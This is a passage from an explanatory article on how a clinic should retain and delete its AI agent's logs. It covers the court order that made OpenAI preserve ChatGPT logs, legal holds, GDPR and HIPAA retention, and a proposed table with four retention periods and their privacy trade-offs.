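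The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

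A clinic that sent prompts to OpenAI that summer without zero retention could no longer assume that OpenAI would delete them after 30 days. Keeping the data was not a breach, because a court had ordered it. But if someone had stolen the preserved logs, the clinic might have had to notify patients whose data it believed OpenAI had deleted months earlier. A company should therefore ask its provider about legal holds before telling a patient or an authority that no copy remains.

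The clinic's longer-lived copies would not necessarily have helped it investigate an incident. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it, to meet legal obligations.

The clinic company can face a similar duty. In the United States, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a company that has just told 600 patients about a breach should expect one. It then has to suspend routine deletion of records about that incident. The GDPR lets a company refuse an erasure request to the extent that it needs the data for a legal claim, but this does not justify keeping sessions unrelated to the claim.

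### A scheme with four periods

No law discussed here prescribes one schedule for an agent's logs. The periods below are a judgement, chosen for a clinic with patients in both Spain and California:

| Records | Period | Who can open them |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts, outputs, tool results and outgoing text, encrypted | 90 days | Two named investigators, acting together |
| Event record: identifiers, times, memory reads and writes, destinations, sizes, versions and permissions | Two years in Madrid, six in Los Angeles | Security and privacy staff |
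| Copies of everything relevant to a suspected breach | Until the investigation and any claims end | Investigators and lawyers |
| Breach register, risk assessments and notices | Six years, or longer if a claim is open | Privacy staff and lawyers |

Keeping full text for ninety days, three times the provider's usual period, gives a company more time to discover an incident while it can still read what the agent sent. Keeping event records for two years would cover a case like the one in New South Wales, where seven months passed between a contractor's upload to ChatGPT and the public announcement. The six-year retention period in Los Angeles follows the cautious reading of HIPAA. A company that reads the rule more narrowly could use two years there as well.

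The event record is less sensitive than the prompts, but it is still personal data. An entry showing that the agent opened patient 4471's file at a fertility clinic reveals something about her even without a diagnosis. The record also shows when each employee used the agent and for what, so the company should bar managers from using the record to measure staff performance.

To run the scheme, someone has to manage the encryption keys, check that data is actually deleted, and search the logs when a patient asks for her data. The company also has to test the event record before a real incident. For example, it can add an invented patient to the database, have the agent send her data to a server the company controls, and ask a colleague to reconstruct the event from the log alone. If the colleague can't name the patient, the log is incomplete.

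If the company deletes a former patient's billing record, the identifier 4471 in an old log entry no longer leads to her name or address. That protects her privacy, but the company could not write to her if it later discovered a breach. It could keep a separate list of identifiers and contact details for as long as it keeps the event record, but it would then hold some data on former patients for longer.

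Deleting the full text after 90 days will also make the company send some unnecessary letters. Suppose the company discovers in the fifth month that its agent had emailed a stranger. The event record shows that the agent had opened 12 patients' files in that session and that the email was 900 characters long. With the text deleted, nobody can tell which patients the email mentioned, so the company would probably have to write to all 12, even if the email concerned only one.
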